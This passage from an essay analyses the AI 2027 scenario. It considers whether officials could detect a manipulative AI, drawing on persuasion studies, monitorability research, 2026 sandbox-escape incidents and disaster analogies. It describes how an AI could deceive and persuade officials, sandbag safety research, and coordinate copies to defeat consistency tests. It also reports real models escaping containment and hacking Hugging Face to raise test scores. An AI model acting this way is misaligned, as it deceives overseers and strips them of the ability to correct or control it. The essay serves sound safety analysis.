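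In its summary of the exchange, the AI Futures Project understood Konnikova to mean that people in ordinary life have to stay open to mutually beneficial alliances. It added that its overall forecast would not change if AIs were bad at manipulation. It also noted that Newsom was a leading contender for the 2028 Democratic nomination, so his smooth manner had evidently not alienated everyone.

A poker player loses almost nothing by using Silver's defense, since the chatter contains little of value. But an official who ignored Agent-5 would give up the best advice in Washington while everyone else kept using it. The official would have to listen to Agent-5 while staying suspicious of it for months, without ever catching it in a lie.

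A real episode from April 2025 gives each of them some support. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that they complained, and the company withdrew it within days. This fits Silver's view that people notice clumsy manipulation. But users had liked the new version in trial comparisons before its release. OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than some expert testers' sense that something was slightly off, so a model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use.

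Konnikova's remark about victims who deny that they were conned matters most to whether a president would reverse course. By the spring of 2028, a president who turned against Agent-5 would have to accept that months of apparently excellent advice had served someone else's purposes.

### Who would build tools against manipulation

Vitalik Buterin proposes countering manipulation by giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal only to them, and warns them when another AI is trying to mislead them. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on users' phones for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Buterin thinks a personal AI could protect people even if it were slightly less intelligent than the AI it was analyzing. Not everyone would need one by 2028, as long as the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important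 decisions had one. Buterin has found that many of these people already consult several AIs.

Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning up to the step where somebody builds the analyzer, because the race ending has no trustworthy competitor to Agent-5. Academics or a small company might learn in 2028 how to align a human-level AI, but he expects that to be too late, and OpenBrain could hold them back with regulations and distractions. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about existing AI. He noted that conversations with chatbots had contributed to delusions in some users, and asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand.

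Agent-2, which is mostly aligned, could do simple checks even if it is much weaker than the system writing the briefings, because it is easier to confirm that a source supports a claim than to write the briefing. It would catch invented facts but might miss a misleading selection of true ones.

Officials could also borrow a test from OpenBrain's safety team. In April 2027 the team can ask Agent-3 to evaluate the same plan twice, describing it once as OpenBrain's work and once as a competitor's, to see whether the answer changes. An official could ask one copy of Agent-5 whether to connect OpenBrain's AI to military networks, and another copy whether to connect a rival company's equally capable AI. But the copies share a memory bank, so they could recognize the test and coordinate their answers. The test would work better on the isolated copies that handle classified material, if they were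 truly isolated.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

AI companies' chatbots can already change people's political opinions. The largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot told to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies. A control group had no such conversation.

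A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) further than a written message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). That works out to about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a written message. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers the closest comparison to the claim about lobbyists. Its main analysis covers 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Some talked to one of several AI models and others to one of five kinds of human persuader, while the controls chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human experts, who included professional political canvassers, changed political attitudes less than the AIs did. In short text conversations, AI already seems to have the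 persuasive skill that the scenario requires, though lobbyists also depend on access, favors and long relationships.

Changing people's opinions can be separate from changing their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a persuasive conversation than after one about a neutral topic. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. People who learned more changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to sign. The researchers warn that it may be hard to get people to engage this much outside a paid survey.

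This result could help Agent-5, because an official can sign off on one of its recommendations without a change of mind. For example, a general with private doubts about autonomous weapons can still authorize them.

Officials should be harder to persuade than survey participants because they know more about their subjects, have staff who argue with them, and answer publicly for their decisions. The experiments also measure the effects of brief contact. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares chatbots with a human advocate who appears in a video for 30 to 60 seconds.

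Agent-5, however, talks to officials for hours every day. If one conversation a month moved an official by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remained a month later, the total shift would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which they probably wouldn't if the AI repeated itself. A 17-point shift would rarely convert a firm opponent, but it could decide the vote of someone who was nearly undecided, and only two votes separate the story's two endings.

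The chatbots in these studies had to change people's opinions, but most officials in December 2027 already think Agent-5 is safe, so it mostly has to keep them from changing their minds. The participants also had other sources of information, and the chatbot had not spent months proving useful to them. The experiments therefore support the claim about an ordinary lobbyist's skill, but they can't show how a president would react to bad news about an adviser who had always seemed to be right.

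### Whether anyone would notice deliberately poor research

Agent-5 has to do excellent research to keep people's trust, while deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, on any work that could expose or stop it. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson argued that people might notice the sandbagging if the AI missed an insight it should have had. In his view, they could then train it to stop holding back, which might even remove its misalignment.

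Kokotajlo thought the AI could avoid this easily. It could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out, or do badly, only the ones that would prevent a takeover. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but they would never persuade enough colleagues. Davidson conceded that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort to compare the AI's ideas with a list from human experts, and that the benefit was uncertain.

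Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why suspicion might not spread. Suppose a worried committee member puts the chance that Agent-5 is plotting at 20%, while a trusting colleague puts it at 2%. Both then see a report that would be five times as likely if Agent-5 were plotting than if it were not. The worried member's estimate rises to 56%, and the trusting member's to only 9%. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the worried member now thinks a plot is more likely than not.

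More evidence would help if it were independent. Three such reports would raise even the trusting member's estimate to about 72%. But three alarms from the same faulty detector are only slightly stronger evidence than one. OpenBrain's probes for deceptive thoughts have this problem, since they sometimes give false alarms and the company can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false.

The scenario is consistent with Kokotajlo's view. Agent-4 sabotages only the small share of safety research that seems likely to succeed, and does the rest properly. Weaker AIs still flag some of its lies. When people ask for an explanation, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. The safety team writes more urgent memos, which add to the many warnings the company already ignores. Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so it illustrates his argument but isn't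 independent evidence for it.

Davidson later suggested that people might find evidence much easier to understand. For example, they might catch an AI trying to copy itself outside the company, or run an experiment showing that it knew a correct answer and withheld it. An AI that had to avoid leaving any such evidence would have fewer ways to take over, although Davidson thought it might still succeed with very complicated plans.

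Lukas Finnveden was less hopeful about such complicated plans. One proposed safeguard is to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. But the judge may be unable to check facts that only the AIs know, and a dishonest AI can make an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the mistake in it.

### Lifland's point about secret tests

Eli Lifland argued that what matters most in 2028 may be whether people can learn to evaluate an AI's goals, more than whether they can build an aligned AI themselves. This is why Agent-4 has to hide the method it uses to check that Agent-5 will serve it.

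Some details of the scenario make this secret look hard to keep. Agent-4 uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. It runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks, finds out which techniques work on larger ones, and then applies them to itself. University researchers already do work like the early steps without OpenBrain's computers. They would be far slower than Agent-4, but they could publish a useful technique before anyone at OpenBrain knew about it.

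Agent-5 might also be easier to inspect than its predecessors. Agent-4 rewrites much of it as readable code, although this code is very long and obscure. Human engineers couldn't get through it in time by themselves, but with Agent-2's help they might understand selected parts, such as those that determine Agent-5's goals.

But a better test would help only if people were willing to use it. OpenBrain would have to let outsiders examine its most valuable secret or have its own staff run the test without Agent-5's help. The committee might demand this in October 2027, but by mid-2028 the leadership would probably ask Agent-5 whether the test was reliable.

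### What monitors can still see

Current AI models often write out their reasoning in words before they act, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. In AI 2027, this largely ends in March 2027, when Agent-3 begins to think in long lists of numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project says that if AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English when they automated AI research, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

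In late 2026, real models are becoming less transparent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showing that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. They are also better at escaping from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, without alerting a monitor that sees only their actions.

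These tests show how well models can hide things when instructed to, but do not measure how often they do so unprompted. Monitors still work in many cases. They caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Real incidents have so far left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning (Rein, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, 2026). In one case, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and the company ended the run a few hours later.

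A model that is harder for people to monitor can still be safer in other ways, which gives companies an argument for releasing it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September although it was better at avoiding monitoring than earlier models. Outside testers may also lack the time and computing power to investigate. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising costs and fast development make their work harder while the models become more difficult to measure.

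The evidence on monitoring therefore supports the AI 2027 scenario more than it did when it was published. People in late 2026 can still catch many misbehaving AIs, but that ability is declining during the period when it must decline for the scenario to hold.

### Whether warning signs have stopped anything

In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused what observers called the first real case of AI escaping human control. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that the company considered highly isolated. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They then identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of material related to the test, hacked it and used what they found to improve their scores.

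Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents had worked over a weekend, and that OpenAI did not monitor its testing system by default. An employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. So some of the people in a position to stop the attack were already fairly familiar with the kind of incident that outsiders saw as a warning shot.

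These incidents did cause some work to stop. OpenAI shut down a separate internal deployment after finding that it had escaped its sandbox, and paused some of its training for two weeks. At AISI, the British government's testing institute, agents given internet access for a cyber test took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and could resume most of its testing by 1 October.

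In each case, people stopped a particular activity, improved its security and resumed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise promises stronger security, monitoring and alignment. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the companies moved quickly to contain their agents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do. Better containment makes another breakout less likely, but it doesn't show whether a well-behaved model is only waiting for a chance to misbehave.

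Governments have done less in response to signs of misalignment. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the hack brought calls for regulation. The resulting kill-switch bill has not become law. No law required OpenAI to disclose what had happened, because the reporting laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June was much stronger, but it concerned people misusing an AI, not an AI with goals of its own.

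Critics can still take some encouragement from 2026. Real institutions have already had clearer public warnings than those in AI 2027, where the public first hears of serious misalignment in October 2027. Companies also paused work when they could cite an incident. In the race ending, the incidents stop once Agent-5 takes over, which counts in its favor. People remember that earlier predictions of AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes did not come true, and dismiss the remaining critics as cranks.

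### What a visible accident adds

Regulators have sometimes had a serious warning for months but acted only after a disaster. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it.

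On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries followed. The FAA at first insisted the aircraft was safe, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes, and did not lift the order until November 2020. The December estimate had been alarming enough to justify an earlier grounding, but officials could dispute it. They could no longer defend waiting after two similar crashes in less than five months.

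An accident in another country can turn a government against a technology it relies on, even one it recently decided to keep. In the fall of 2010, when nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within four days of the tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011, the government had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. By that summer, parliament had voted to close all of Germany's reactors by the end of 2022.

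Both accidents were visible to everyone, and investigators could study them without relying on the technology they were investigating. People also quickly agreed on roughly what had gone wrong. There is no such agreement about Covid-19, Yudkowsky's example of a disaster that changed too little, because experts still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. The White House did order a pause in federal funding for dangerous virus research, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

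Agent-5 avoids causing any disaster that people could trace to it, so critics can't count on one in 2028. The October memo is the closest the story comes to such a disaster, but it is more like the FAA's estimate of future 737 MAX crashes than the actual crash in Ethiopia. Governments could partly make up for the lack of a visible disaster by deciding in advance which findings would require a shutdown, such as proof that a model had sabotaged safety research or tried to copy itself. AI 2027 doesn't specify what behavior would count as suspicious under its August 2027 shutdown system, and in October the committee is still arguing about whether the evidence is good enough.
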